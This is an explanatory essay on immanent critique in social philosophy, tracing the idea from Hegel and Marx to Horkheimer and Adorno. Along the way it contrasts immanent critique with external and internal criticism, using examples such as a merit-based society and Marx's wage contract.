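# Immanent critique and how it differs from external and internal social criticism

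## What is immanent critique, and how does it differ from external and internal criticism?

Immanent critique is criticism of a society, or a practice within it, by standards the critic finds in that society or practice. The critic tries to show that following these standards faithfully brings about what they condemn, so that trying harder will not help. This goes further than pointing out a gap between what people profess and what they do. The idea comes from the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel (1770–1831) and from Karl Marx, who adapted it. In the twentieth century it passed to the Frankfurt School, a line of philosophers and social theorists that began in the 1930s with Max Horkheimer, Theodor Adorno and their colleagues at the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Theory (Frankfurt School)* (2023) treats it as common ground for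 most of the school, whose members disagree about much else.

### Social criticism, practices and norms

Most complaints about other people are not social criticism. In *What is Immanent Critique?*, Titus Stahl (2013) gives the example of a friend, John, who turns up late. If John is late because he is careless, anyone who complains is criticising John, and an apology from him would settle the complaint. But if nobody in John's circle arrives at the hour they promised, his lateness is an instance of a custom. A critic can then use it to criticise the custom, which John's apology would not change.

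Social criticism judges practices by some standard. Usually the critic also wants the practice to change, and Stahl's fuller definition includes this aim. On that definition, the critic means to convince the people concerned that the practice's failure to meet the standard gives them a reason to change it. Tricking them into it would not count. They do not have to share the standard at the outset. On Stahl's view, someone who measures modern life against the morality of the Bible is engaged in social criticism, even though many of the people criticized care little for the Bible.

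A practice is a pattern of activity that people carry on together under shared rules, such as wage labour or schooling. In *Between forms of life and immanent criticism*, Simon Susen (2022) lists the features that the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi, the best-known defender of immanent critique today, uses to identify a practice. It usually consists of a sequence of actions, which people repeat largely out of habit. It has rules that separate right moves from wrong ones, and a purpose, though perhaps not one that any participant has in mind. A pupil who sits an examination, for example, takes part in a practice without having agreed to it.

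A norm is a standard for what people ought to do, whether or not anyone has stated it. It differs from a regularity because people can break it. If everyone in an office happens to eat at one o'clock, a colleague who eats at two has done nothing wrong. The people in John's circle could likewise all just happen to run late, or they could have a norm of lateness, so that a guest who arrived exactly on time would embarrass the host. Susen also reports a difference between norms and descriptions. If a description doesn't match the world, the description is wrong, but if people's conduct doesn't match a norm, we ordinarily assume that the conduct is wrong. Immanent critique casts doubt on that assumption, because it concludes that something is wrong with the norm as well.

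Jaeggi (2025), in *How to Derive Ought from Is*, argues that a critic can find norms in a practice instead of bringing them from outside. When a doctor orders needless ultrasound scans for the money, people say "That's not really a doctor", which both describes and condemns. The remark needs no separate moral premise about how doctors should behave, because attending to what patients need is part of being a doctor. "This is no longer a democratic constitutional state" works the same way. Such norms are called constitutive because the practice would not be what it is without them. For Jaeggi, they arise within practices, and the gap between what a thing is and what it ought to be lies in the thing itself. Many philosophers, following David Hume and G. E. Moore, hold that one cannot validly infer an *ought* from an *is*. Jaeggi replies that social facts like doctoring or promising contain norms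 from the start, so the critic does not leap from bare fact to value.

### Three critics of a society that rewards merit

In *The Limits of Immanent Critique*, Rachel Fraser (2023) distinguishes internal criticism from immanent critique using the example of a society whose members believe that talent and hard work, not birth, should decide how far a person gets in life. An external critic can easily be added to her example.

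External criticism judges a practice by a standard whose justification does not depend on that practice. An external critic of the merit society might say that nobody earns the talents they are born with, so it is unjust to distribute incomes and positions by talent, however fair the contest. The critic could also use a more exact standard from the political philosopher John Rawls, which Fraser lists among the principles a critic might start from: inequalities are permissible only if they benefit the worst off. If the riches of the able do nothing for the poorest, the society fails Rawls's test, even if every post goes to the ablest candidate and its members sincerely believe in merit. "External" describes the standard, not the critic, who may have lived in the merit society since birth.

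Internal criticism holds people to norms they already accept and assumes that they could meet them. An internal critic of the merit society objects that birth still decides who gets ahead more than talent or hard work does, although its members believe that talent should decide. The society happens to have this fault and could correct it, perhaps with scholarships or anonymous job applications, without changing its ideal of merit. Stahl gives the example of a country whose foreign-policy makers see themselves as champions of human rights while its actions abroad show no regard for them. A critic who points this out asks only that the policy match the policymakers' view of themselves.

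The norms people already accept are not always obvious. Fraser contrasts two eighteenth-century campaigners for women's education. Mary Wollstonecraft argued that education makes women better wives and mothers, which her readers already wanted them to be. Olympe de Gouges argued that women are men's equals, and Fraser takes her to be demanding that society adopt a new standard. But de Gouges was writing in 1791, two years after the French Revolution's Declaration of the Rights of Man, and she might well have been holding the revolutionaries to a standard they had already declared. Whether her criticism was external or internal depends on what the revolutionaries had committed themselves to when they wrote "man".

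The immanent critic of the merit society agrees with the internal critic that birth decides too much, but explains it differently. According to Fraser's critic, the ideal of merit holds that people's prospects should depend on work and talent, and that unequal outcomes are just if talent produced them. In a society that lives by both principles, the able grow richer than the rest, with full approval, and pass their advantage on to their children. In time, inherited advantage matters more than talent in deciding who gets on. By living according to the ideal, people have created a society that violates it.

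Even if nobody cheats, employers always choose the best candidate, and parents do no more than help their own children, the best candidates after a generation or two will mostly be the children of earlier winners. Fraser writes that this critic "uncovers not hypocrisy, but a practical contradiction." Hypocrisy means professing a norm without sincerely following it, whereas in a practical contradiction, acting on a practice's own norms brings about what those norms forbid.

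The two diagnoses call for different remedies. In Jaeggi's account, as Susen reports it, internal criticism aims to restore a lost harmony between norm and reality. On the immanent view, that harmony never existed, and the contradiction can be resolved only if both the norm and the reality change. In the merit society, this might mean giving up the belief that any inequality produced by talent is just, and limiting how unequal incomes can become for the sake of the other half of the ideal.

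Fraser offers these claims about merit as illustrations and says expressly that she is not committed to them. They are not established facts, and the immanent critic's claim is much harder to prove. We can measure whether birth outweighs talent in a country, but to show that rewarding merit *must* lead there, the critic has to establish a cause. A defender of the ideal can reply that heavy inheritance taxes and well-funded schools everywhere would let the winners' children start level with everyone else. If that would work, the society has only fallen short of its ideal, and the internal critic is right. The two critics can therefore agree on every figure about who gets which job and still disagree about whether the ideal is to blame.

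### What the immanent critic hopes to gain

Immanent critique is harder to carry through, so a critic needs a reason to attempt it. Stahl's is that external criticism seems to claim too much and internal criticism too little. The external critic of the merit society has to tell people who believe in merit that they are mistaken about justice, and explain how a critic could know this without consulting anything they think or do. The internal critic avoids that burden but can ask only for consistency, which a society that professes merit and rewards birth could achieve either by rewarding merit or by no longer professing it. Carl-Göran Heidegren (2013) raises the same problem for criticism that measures reality against an ideal, asking why reality should always be what gives way.

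Immanent critique is meant to be a middle course between external criticism, which judges a society by outside standards, and internal criticism, which only demands that it be consistent with its own. The immanent critic starts from a standard that members of the society already hold or live by, so they cannot dismiss it as somebody else's. The criticism then goes further than they expected, because it gives them grounds for revising the standard as well as their conduct. For example, a believer in merit who follows the argument through is supposed to reach a different view of what merit can justify, starting from that belief.

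Stahl acknowledges that anyone who defends immanent critique has to explain how a norm can exist in a practice if it is neither the way people regularly behave nor what they consciously believe. They also have to explain how the critic finds out which norms these are, and why the people concerned should care. Philosophers still dispute whether anyone can do all of this. Fraser argues that the prospects are bleak, while Michael O'Connor, in *The Mechanics of Critique*, proposes a model of immanent critique meant to answer her.

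### How authors use the labels

Authors use these terms differently, so a difference in wording can easily be mistaken for a disagreement. In *Reason, Recognition, and Internal Critique*, Antti Kauppinen (2002) uses both "internal" and "immanent" for criticism that appeals to the commitments of the people it addresses. He distinguishes two kinds. Simple internal critique appeals to norms that people openly avow. His example is the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, whose declared purpose is to bring wealth to developing countries but whose practices, he says, all too often do the opposite for the poor majority. Reconstructive internal critique appeals to norms that nobody has spelled out but that show in people's feelings and in the small ways they punish one another. Kauppinen imagines a Taliban recruit who beats a woman for being outdoors at the wrong hour and is sure that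 his religion requires it, yet feels a vague guilt. The guilt is a sign of a norm of respect for persons that the recruit has never put into words.

Stahl distinguishes the two differently. He uses "internal" for criticism that takes up people's own understanding of what they are doing, and "immanent" for criticism by norms that lie in the practice and go beyond both behaviour and belief. Jaeggi's definition, unlike his, requires that the practice defeat the norm. In Heidegren's summary, her immanent critic begins from norms that are constitutive of a practice and argues that they cannot be realised without contradiction, or that putting them into effect necessarily turns them against their original intention. This critic does not accuse the community of betraying its ideals, but aims to change both the norms and the reality.

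The term "immanent critique" also has an older, looser use, in which the target is a book or a theory. *Immanent Critique* (Stahl, 2019), an entry in a reference work on the Frankfurt School philosopher Jürgen Habermas, distinguishes criticising a theory immanently, by showing that it fails on its own assumptions, from criticising a social practice immanently, by principles reconstructed from that practice. This section covers only criticism of practices.

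From here on, "immanent critique" has a meaning close to Jaeggi's: criticism of a practice by norms found in it, which shows that the practice itself frustrates those norms, so that both must change. "Internal criticism" covers every case in which the critic holds people to norms they accept, including norms they have never stated, and assumes that they could meet them. Criticism of Kauppinen's recruit is therefore internal, because he could obey the unstated norm tomorrow by putting down the stick. Criticism of the ideal of merit is still immanent when the ideal is written into a country's constitution and taught in its schools, if the critic can show that living by the ideal defeats it.

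## How did Hegel and Marx come to criticise a thing by its own standard?

The idea that a thing can fail by its own standard began as an answer to a problem about knowledge, and later became a way of criticising societies. Suppose an astronomer tells an astrologer that astrology fails the tests of science, and the astrologer replies that he never accepted those tests. The astronomer may well be right, but so far she has only asserted that her kind of knowledge is the genuine kind, and the astrologer can assert the same about his. Hegel describes this stalemate in the Introduction to his *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), writing that "one arid assurance is just as valid as another."

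### Testing knowledge without an outside standard

To test a claim to knowledge, we need a standard. But at the start of the inquiry, nobody has shown which standard is right, and anyone who tried to show it would already be claiming to know something.

Hegel thinks we cannot solve this problem by examining our ability to know before we use it. If knowing is a tool that alters whatever it touches, subtracting the alterations would only give us back the object as it was before we picked up the tool, and we would have learned nothing about it. The plan also assumes a great deal, above all that knowledge and reality are separate.

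Hegel objects that if a critic simply chooses a standard and applies it, the standard lies in the critic, and whatever the critic judges by it "would not necessarily have to recognize the standard." The astrologer is in this position, as is anyone who hears their society condemned by principles they do not share.

Hegel's solution starts from what people do when they claim to know something. An engineer who says that a bridge is safe distinguishes between the bridge as it is and the bridge as she takes it to be, and accepts that she could be wrong. Her claim therefore sets a standard that her own belief might fail to meet. Hegel thinks that the same holds for whole ways of knowing. People who rely on a particular way of knowing have some idea of what is real, and they think that this way of knowing lets them grasp it. A philosopher can therefore compare what they manage to know with what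 they say knowledge is. The philosopher needs no other standard and, Hegel says, has only to look on.

When a claim to knowledge does not match its standard, people first try to repair the claim and leave the standard alone, just as they would replace a shelf that measured too short without doubting the ruler. But in Hegel's test, the standard is an idea of reality that belongs to the way of knowing being tested. When people discover that they cannot know anything of the kind they had in mind, they also discover that what they took for reality was only their picture of it. They have to give up the standard along with the claim, and they form a new idea of what is real, which they can test in turn. Hegel calls this process "experience".

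As Stahl points out, Hegel's procedure goes beyond internal criticism because people who apply their standard to themselves can end up with a different one.

### "Now is night"

The first way of knowing that Hegel tests is sense-certainty, the belief that we know the world best by taking in what is in front of us without describing it, comparing it or thinking about it. In *The Phenomenology of Mind* (J. B. Baillie's English translation), Hegel grants that this looks like the richest knowledge, because the observer has left nothing out, and the truest, because the observer has added nothing. On this view, what is real is the particular thing here and now, which exists whether or not anybody knows about it.

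Hegel asks someone who believes that immediate sense experience gives the truest knowledge to say what "now" is. The believer answers that now is night. Hegel suggests writing the answer down, since a truth can't lose anything by being written down. When they look at the paper at noon, the sentence is false.

This is a fair test even though the believer never promised that the sentence would stay true, because the believer did say that the real thing is there whether or not anyone is aware of it, and by noon the night is gone. "Now" has lasted from midnight until noon, since it applied to the night and applies equally well to the day. Philosophers call a term or thought that fits any number of particular things a universal. The believer meant to pick out the most particular thing imaginable and has picked out something completely general. The same happens with "here", which applies to a tree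 and then, when the believer turns round, to a house.

Adding a date and time would keep the sentence true. "It is night at two in the morning on 5 March" is still true at noon. But dates and hours are concepts that relate one moment to others, and the believer claimed to know the moment without any concepts.

The believer has two further defences. The first is to say that it is day now because *I* see that it is. But another person looking at a house sees it just as directly as I see the tree in front of me, and "I" is no more particular than "now", since everyone can say it. The second defence is to refuse all comparisons and look at one thing, ignoring other times and other people. Hegel then takes up the believer's position and asks them to point to the "now" they mean. By the time they have pointed, it is over. A longer now, such as this hour, contains many minutes, and each minute contains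 many shorter moments, so even pointing involves taking many moments together as one.

Language raises the same difficulty. Someone who insists that "this bit of paper" is real has used words that fit every bit of paper.

If Hegel had stopped after showing that the written sentence "Now is night" is false by noon, the believer in sense-certainty could have complained that he had refuted only a clumsy version of the view. He therefore lets the believer offer two defences, first moving the certainty from the object to the observer, and then to the single act of looking. In this way he tries to show that the fault lies in the claim itself and that no restatement will help.

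### Determinate negation

Hegel thinks that a position always fails in a specific way, and that the way it fails shows what should replace it. He calls this determinate negation. A sceptic would miss this if they concluded from the argument so far only that the senses give us no knowledge, and then waited to refute the next theory.

Sense-certainty failed because the believer could not pick out a particular thing without using general terms. The next position therefore has to accept general terms, which sense-certainty had ruled out, as part of knowing. This position is perception, the view that what we know are things with properties. The bit of paper is now something white, thin and rectangular, as other things can be too. Hegel can then test whether perception, in turn, meets its own standard.

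For a social critic, this is the most attractive part of the method. If it works, a critic who understands exactly how a practice fails will also learn how to change it, without having to find the remedy elsewhere. The immanent critic of the merit society reasoned this way when deciding which half of the ideal to abandon.

Hegel also holds that each new position follows from the last by necessity, although this happens "behind the back of consciousness." The people concerned think they have simply come across a better object of knowledge, while the philosopher sees that it grew out of the failure of the old one.

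The failure of one position probably never points to just one successor. Waibel (2022), in *Consciousness in Its Own Self Provides Its Own Standard*, defends Hegel's method as a still useful way of thinking, but calls the story he tells an invented history. She considers the order of the stages systematic but also partly arbitrary. Hegel took his examples from what a man of his time happened to know, and would choose others today. Even the step from sense-certainty to perception does not seem necessary. Someone who accepted that knowledge requires general terms could decide that the world consists of passing events, which we sort into kinds, rather than lasting things with properties. Hegel's argument is therefore stronger against the old position than for the new one.

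### Did Hegel only look on?

Hegel never called his method immanent critique, and James Gordon Finlayson doubts that Adorno's version of it descends from Hegel's. Karin de Boer, in *Hegel's Conception of Immanent Critique* (2012), questions whether Hegel found his standards in the positions he criticised or put them there himself.

Her evidence starts with an 1802 essay from a journal that Hegel edited with the philosopher Friedrich Schelling. In it, Hegel already rejects criticism by decree. An opponent who does not recognise the critic's idea of philosophy will regard the criticism as a "foreign court of justice" and ignore the verdict. A proper critic therefore appeals to the idea of philosophy in the opponent's own work, though it may be stunted there, and shows that the work falls short of it.

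It is hard to say what this idea includes. De Boer finds that Hegel takes for granted that philosophy must form a system and must overcome fixed oppositions, such as the one between the inner and the outer world. The first requirement rules out the early Romantics, including Friedrich Schlegel, who deliberately published his philosophy in fragments. It is hard to see why Schlegel should have accepted that his own work implicitly aimed at a system. He could fairly have objected that Hegel was judging it by an external standard.

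De Boer argues that Hegel does the same on a larger scale in the *Phenomenology*. Hegel says that he merely watches each way of knowing test itself, but from the beginning he treats every standard he meets as a limited version of reason as such, and he already assumes that reason overcomes oppositions and builds systems. In the *Philosophy of Right* (1821), his book on law, morality and the state, the idea of the state plays the role that reason plays in the *Phenomenology*. Some theorists explain the state entirely by individual rights, and others entirely by individual conscience. Hegel maintains that rights and conscience both belong to a larger whole, the rational state, and he judges each theory by its failure to recognise this. He can present himself as an observer only because he has already defined that whole.

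De Boer concludes that Hegel's criterion is "neither completely immanent nor completely external." He finds it, or something like it, in what he criticises, but he also finds other things there and decides himself which of them is essential. For example, Hegel saw that modern economic life produces poverty, yet he treated the state's power to contain the damage as more fundamental than the economy's tendency to cause it. She sees no reason to consider the destructive tendency less essential to modern society.

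The objection is stronger against some of Hegel's arguments than others. His test of sense-certainty doesn't depend on a grand idea of reason. The believer says that what is real is particular and that we can know it without concepts, and Hegel can challenge this using only the written sentence and the pointing finger. He needs his wider idea of reason when he claims that all the failures form a single series ending in absolute knowledge. Social critics face the harder case, because a society is more like the series than like a single belief. It contains many norms, some of which conflict, so a critic who presents one of them as the society's own standard has made a choice. De Boer thinks that critics need not give up immanent critique, but that they should stop posing as impartial observers and admit their own part in producing the standard.

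### Marx's letter to Ruge

In September 1843, the 25-year-old Marx wrote to his friend Arnold Ruge about a journal they were planning to publish in Paris. He said that the reformers they knew agreed about what they wanted to get away from, but would have to admit that none of them had a precise idea of what ought to happen. He regarded this as an advantage, because they would have to discover the new world by criticising the old one instead of designing it in advance.

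Marx contrasts this approach with that of socialists such as Étienne Cabet, whose *Voyage en Icarie* described a communist utopia in detail. A critic who presents such a system asks people to kneel before it. Marx proposes instead to "develop for the world new principles from the existing principles of the world." He wants to show people what they are already fighting for, whether or not they realise it.

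Marx gives the example of a German dispute over whether to have assemblies of estates, in which deputies sat for the different ranks of society, or a representative system. Many socialists thought the question beneath them. Marx says the critic should join in and argue for representation, which is the better system and has the support of a large party. The critic should then show this party what its demand implies when taken generally. In Marx's view, the dispute over assemblies is the political form of a deeper one, about whether human beings or private property should rule. He says of the party that "its victory is also its defeat," because supporters of representation who grasped this would have to go beyond their own programme.

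This is still close to Hegel. The critic starts from a position that people hold, follows it further than they have, and expects it to change in the process. Marx writes that reason has always existed, though not always in a rational form, and that the modern state constantly assumes that reason has already been realised. This assumption brings the state into conflict with itself, because its ideal purpose does not fit the real conditions it depends on.

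Marx soon moved further from Hegel than the letter suggests. According to Stahl, Marx rejects two of Hegel's assumptions. The first is that practices contain standards of justification so fully that the critic has nothing to add. The second is that each practice has a kind of inner unity, so that a historian can describe its development as progress in justification. Marx thinks that domination shapes social practices and that groups with opposed interests take part in them. Each group has its own view of what the practice is, and one group usually succeeds in passing off its view as impartial. A critic who simply accepted the practice's apparent standard would therefore be accepting the dominant group's view.

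### Explaining where a contradiction comes from

In *Critique of Hegel's Philosophy of Right*, a manuscript from the same year, Marx goes through Hegel's account of the state paragraph by paragraph, looking for places where it contradicts itself. He left the manuscript unfinished, and it was not published until 1927.

One contradiction concerns the legislature. The constitution lays down what the legislature may do, so the legislature has no right to change it. But as new laws accumulate, they alter the constitution anyway. Hegel knew this, and said that the constitution changes imperceptibly, without the change taking the form of a change. Marx replies that Hegel has replaced one contradiction with another, because the legislature now does gradually in practice what the law forbids it to do openly.

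In a passage that Stahl quotes at length, Marx describes "vulgar criticism", which finds contradictions everywhere and stops there. He compares vulgar critics to people who used to dismiss the Christian doctrine of the Trinity by pointing out that one is not three. Their objection is correct, but it does not explain why so many people believed the doctrine. For Marx, true criticism shows how the Trinity came into being in the human mind. True criticism of a constitution likewise explains why its contradictions exist and why that kind of state has to have them. Hegel made the opposite mistake, according to Marx, because he saw the contradictions on the surface and assumed that they formed a unity underneath.

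Marx attempts an explanation of this kind for the assembly of estates. Hegel wanted the assembly to mediate between the government and the people. Marx observes that its members would have to represent the people against the government and the government against the people. He then asks how anyone came to want such a body. In the Middle Ages, he says, a person's rank determined both how they lived and their political standing, so the estates were already political bodies. In the modern state, people's private occupations give them no share in government, and officials manage public affairs. The assembly is supposed to join what modern society has separated without ending the separation. That separation causes the contradiction, so better drafting would not remove it.

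The immanent critic of the merit society needed this kind of explanation, while the internal critic did not. The explanation also affects the remedy. Marx thinks the people themselves must become the principle of the constitution, with the right to give themselves a new one. Schuringa (2021) reads the manuscript as an argument for radical democracy, and finds Marx's criticism far more radical than suggested by the familiar image of him taking over Hegel's philosophy and turning it the right way up.

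### The wage contract

The best-known case of a society measured against its own ideals comes from Marx's mature work. *Capital Volume One* (1867) begins its account of wage labour in the market, where an employer and a worker agree terms. The worker sells labour-power, meaning the capacity to work, for a limited time. Marx quotes Hegel to support the point that somebody who sold it once and for all would become a slave. He calls the market "a very Eden of the innate rights of man" because neither party forces the other, both are equal before the law, each trades only what they own, and each looks after their own interests.

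Workers are free in two senses, however. They are free to sell their labour-power, and they are free of anything else to sell. They have no raw materials or tools to make their own goods, and no food to live on until those goods are sold. Marx remarks that a long history, not nature, produced the division between people with money and people with nothing but their capacity to work.

Marx then turns to what happens in the factory, where the worker works under the employer's control and the employer owns whatever the worker makes. This follows from the contract. An employer who buys a day's labour-power may use it for the day, just as someone who hires a horse for the day may use the horse.

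Marx works through the costs of a cotton spinner's day to show where the profit comes from. He assumes that the value of any commodity, including labour-power, depends on how much labour people normally need to produce it. If a worker's daily necessities take six hours of labour to produce, and six hours of labour are worth three shillings, then a day's labour-power is worth three shillings. The employer pays exactly that. The spinner turns ten pounds of cotton into yarn in six hours.

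| | Six-hour day | Twelve-hour day |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 10s. | 20s. |
| Wear on the spindles | 2s. | 4s. |
| The spinner's wage | 3s. | 3s. |
| **Total cost** | **15s.** | **27s.** |
| **Value of the yarn** | **15s.** | **30s.** |
| **Surplus** | **none** | **3s.** |

After six hours, the spinner has added three shillings to the value of the cotton. This only covers the wage, so the employer has made no profit. But the employer has bought the whole day. If the spinner works for twelve hours, the cotton and the wear on the spindles cost twice as much and the yarn is worth twice as much. The wage stays the same, because feeding and housing the spinner costs no more. The employer keeps the difference of three shillings, which comes from six hours of unpaid work.

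Most economists today reject the theory of value behind these figures, and without it the claim that the second six hours are unpaid needs another defence. The point about control does not depend on the theory, because whatever determines the price of yarn, the spinner spends twelve hours taking orders from someone who was an equal when they signed the contract.

### Contradiction or deception?

Marx thinks the market misleads people only when they mistake it for the whole of capitalist society. Free-trade economists do this when they judge that society by the free and equal individuals they see in the market and overlook what happens inside the factory. But what they see in the market is real, since the employer in Marx's example has not lied to the spinner or held back part of the wage. Marx insists that both sides have kept the laws of exchange and that everyone has received full value.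 Fraud cannot be the problem, because Marx set up the example so that all the dealing is honest.

Whether the wage contract is also a practical contradiction depends on what "free" and "equal" mean. If a free contract is one that nobody forces you to sign, and an equal exchange is one in which both sides get full value, then the spinner's contract satisfies both norms and nothing in the factory violates them. A critic who objects to the factory needs another standard. But if freedom also means not having to live under somebody else's command, then people who keep the contract bring about what their own norm forbids. The critic then has to show that this wider meaning belongs to wage labour itself and is not just the critic's preference.

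Marx's account gives some support for this. Workers are not allowed to sell their labour-power permanently, which suggests that wage labour already includes a norm against handing over one's whole person. Yet workers who own nothing else must keep selling it, and over a lifetime they may sell most of what they could not sell all at once. Employers also depend on workers owning nothing else, because people with their own looms and enough food would have little reason to spend half the day working for nothing. If so, the conflict between this norm and the lifelong sale of labour-power is not accidental.

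A defender of wage labour will answer that the spinner, unlike a slave, can give notice, look for a better master, and do as they like in the evening. That difference is real, but how much it matters depends on what happens to workers who give notice and on whether the other masters in town offer anything better. Those questions are about particular labour markets, and analysing the contract alone cannot answer them.

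Marx's readers have also argued for decades about whether he thought capitalism unjust. Marx shows that the employer gets twice as much value from the spinner's day as he pays for it, then comments that this is lucky for the buyer but "by no means an injury" to the seller. The philosopher Allen Wood argued in the 1970s that Marx meant such remarks literally. On Wood's reading, Marx thought that we can judge a transaction just or unjust only by the standards that fit its economic system, and by capitalism's standards the wage bargain is just. Ziyad Husami and G. A. Cohen argued that Marx did think capitalism unjust. Marx's tone supports them, since in the same chapters he calls the making of the surplus a trick and compares the worker to someone who has brought their own hide to market and can expect nothing but a hiding.

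De Boer thinks Marx's criticism in any case gets its force from a standard he presents as universal, whether that is justice, humanity or an end to people's alienation from themselves. If she is right, he faces the same difficulty as Hegel. If Wood is right, Marx cannot use the wage contract to show that capitalism fails by its own standard of justice, but he might still use it to show that capitalism fails by its own standard of freedom.

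### Which change does the contradiction demand?

Stahl objects that even if Marx shows that wage labour defeats its own norm of freedom, he still cannot tell us what to do about it. Hegel could hope to infer the remedy from the failure, because he thought that practices have a conceptual content, which each failure develops further. Marx gave up that idea, so according to Stahl he can establish that a practice is inconsistent and that people must overcome it somehow, but not that they should change it in one particular way.

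Several changes would remove the inconsistency in the spinner's case. The workers could own the mill together. The state could pay everyone enough to live on, so that nobody had to take a job on bad terms. People could also stop believing in freedom and equality and openly accept a society of masters and servants.

Marx's demand for an explanation narrows the choice of remedies. If spinners submit to the employer because they have no materials or tools, a kinder foreman will not help. A remedy then has to change who owns the mill or what happens to people who own nothing. But this still leaves cooperatives, state ownership, small workshops and a guaranteed income, and it gives people who would rather drop the norm of freedom no reason to keep it.

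Marx did not think philosophers would have to decide what was better, because he expected capitalism to produce a working class that would know this without their help. Stahl replies that no such united class has ever existed and that critics of other practices could not count on finding one.

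## Did Horkheimer and Adorno think that immanent critique could still work?

Horkheimer and Adorno thought that immanent critique could still reveal what was wrong with their society, but they came to doubt that it could do so unaided. Marx had counted on the working class to see through capitalism, and on capitalism's defenders to praise it as free and fair, which gave the critic a standard to judge it by. The Nazis closed the Institute for Social Research in 1933, and Horkheimer went on directing it from exile in New York. By 1937, when he set out his programme, he no longer trusted the working class to see through capitalism. Over the next decade, he and Adorno began to think that capitalism's defenders were also ceasing to praise it as free and fair.

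### Horkheimer's programme of 1937

In *Traditional and Critical Theory* (1937), Horkheimer contrasts traditional theory with critical theory. A traditional theorist, such as a physicist, states a few general propositions, derives others from them and checks the results against the facts. Horkheimer accepts this as a way of mastering nature but objects to social scientists copying it. An economist who does so treats unemployment as a fact to record and predict, like the weather, although people produce it by the way they organise work. The same economist may campaign against unemployment as a citizen, but keeps that separate from the research.

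Critical theorists examine society itself rather than trying to remove "one or other abuse", because they think that abuses follow from the way society is organised. An internal critic who catches employers cheating on wages asks them to stop, whereas Horkheimer wants to know what happens even when employers pay what they owe.

Horkheimer's answer starts from the ideas the middle class used to explain its own order, such as free exchange, free competition and the harmony of interests. The critic takes these ideas seriously and follows them to their conclusion. The critic also uses economic terms like "value" and "productivity" exactly as the existing order does, since a nobler meaning of "productive" would only be the critic's own invention. But Horkheimer argues that accepting these categories critically "contains simultaneously their condemnation".

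Free competition shows how this is supposed to work. Each person pursues their own happiness, and together they are meant to sustain the whole society. But the winners of one round enter the next with more than the losers, and eventually a few people hold enormous power while most have become weaker. In a postscript to the essay, Horkheimer lists several similar reversals: fair exchange deepens injustice, a free economy turns into monopoly, and productive work becomes fixed in arrangements that hold production back. If he is right that people cause these results by following the principle, each is a practical contradiction.

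The claim about monopoly is probably the easiest of these to believe, but a defender of competition can reply that governments can break up monopolies. Horkheimer answers that the managers of large firms gain influence first over minor courts and officials and finally over the state. He says little to show that this must happen everywhere.

The form of his theory makes such gaps hard to close. A traditional theorist would say that *if* a society exchanges goods under certain conditions, crises will follow. Horkheimer instead makes one long judgement about existing capitalism, which he calls an "existential judgment". He says that capitalism brought real progress and freed individuals, but that its basic form keeps producing the same tensions more and more sharply, and that it is now driving humanity into barbarism. He admits that there are no general criteria for judging the theory as a whole,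 and that nobody can observe the change it aims at until it has happened. Someone who doubts that competition must end in monopoly will therefore want better evidence.

Horkheimer also uses a second standard. He thinks that the idea of a reasonable society, one that meets the needs of all its members, is already "immanent in human work", although neither individuals nor common opinion grasp it correctly. This is much harder to establish than the claim that economists praise free competition. A spinner works to make yarn and earn a wage, and it takes an argument to show that this work also aims at a reasonable society. Horkheimer says that people need a certain concern to notice such aims. This raises the question de Boer asked about Hegel, whether the critic has found the standard or supplied it.

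Horkheimer does not think that agreement from the working class, or any other class, would show that the theory is right. Workers experience the misery that capitalism causes, but their situation is "no guarantee of correct knowledge", and their rulers divide them. Intellectuals who simply repeat what workers currently think do not help them. Horkheimer writes that the theory has nothing on its side except "concern for the abolition of social injustice".

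### Ideals that have lost their roots

Horkheimer already worried about the ideals themselves in his 1937 essay. When factory owners ran their own businesses, they had to make contracts and keep them, and people admired keeping one's word and independent judgement partly because their living depended on both. In a society of huge firms under salaried managers, few people have that independence. What the masses are told to believe now comes straight from the ruling bureaucracies, and according to Horkheimer nobody really believes it. In a note on nationalist propaganda, he adds that a speaker's power over his listeners grows when they realise he doesn't believe his own words. A critic who exposed such a speaker as a hypocrite would be telling the audience something it already knew and liked about him.

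Ten years later, in *Eclipse of Reason* (1947), Horkheimer tried to explain why ideals such as justice, equality and freedom had become weak. The book grew out of five lectures he gave at Columbia University in 1944. Silva, in *Max Horkheimer. Eclipse da razão*, connects it with what Horkheimer had lived through since leaving Germany, including the murder of the European Jews and the fate of the socialist revolutions.

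Horkheimer's explanation is that people now mean something different by "reason". Philosophers from Plato to the German idealists believed that we could use reason to discover which ends are worth pursuing, because the world itself had a rational order. He calls this objective reason. Most people now mean subjective reason, the ability to find suitable means to whatever ends we happen to have. In this sense, we can show that an end is reasonable only by naming a further end that it serves.

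Reason in the older sense was supposed to support justice and equality. People still honour these ideals, and some countries have written them into their highest laws, but Horkheimer says they "have lost their intellectual roots". He thinks that saying justice and freedom are better than injustice and oppression now sounds as empty as saying that an egg is better than milk. Suppose a powerful group finds it useful to abolish majority rule, and a critic tells its members that they are betraying democracy. They reply that democracy was a good instrument for keeping the peace, but they have found a better one. By their own idea of reason, they are mistaken only if the plan fails.

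Horkheimer had expressed the same worry in an earlier essay, *The End of Reason*, where he wrote that the young had lost confidence in the basic concepts of civilisation and that fascism had strengthened their suspicions.

In the last chapter of *Eclipse of Reason*, Horkheimer still gives philosophy a task that is recognisably immanent critique. Philosophy should confront what exists with the claims of its own concepts, in order to criticise the relation between the two and so go beyond both.

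Horkheimer can consistently recommend immanent critique after arguing that the concepts have become empty shells, because people can still hold an ideal they cannot prove. A judge who could never refute a sceptic about justice can still be ashamed of a rigged trial, so a critic can shame the judge without first proving that justice matters. Horkheimer's diagnosis matters most when people are ready to drop the ideal, because the critic then has to give them a reason to keep it. Shea (2021), in *Postmetaphysical Conundrums*, credits *Eclipse of Reason* with a developed answer to this crisis and contrasts it in this respect with *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, which Horkheimer and Adorno wrote together during the war.

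### Inside the culture and outside it

Crane reports in *Rescue of the Enlightenment (October 1946)* that when Horkheimer and Adorno discussed a new book that month, Horkheimer wanted to start from politics, while Adorno proposed an immanent critique of philosophical categories that would bring out their social content. Adorno said more about what he expected from the method in his 1949 essay "Cultural Criticism and Society".

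The essay begins by attacking cultural critics, writers who lament the decline of standards. They talk as if they possessed the culture that everyone else lacks, although they owe their education and income to the society they look down on. They complain about people's greed for consumer goods but say little about those who go without.

Adorno then considers two ways of doing better. A transcendent critic judges a whole culture from outside, usually by calling it ideology, meaning beliefs or self-images that a form of domination produces and that help sustain it. An immanent critic confronts the culture with norms it has itself developed. Adorno mostly discusses these approaches in relation to works of art and thought, so a novel is a convenient example.

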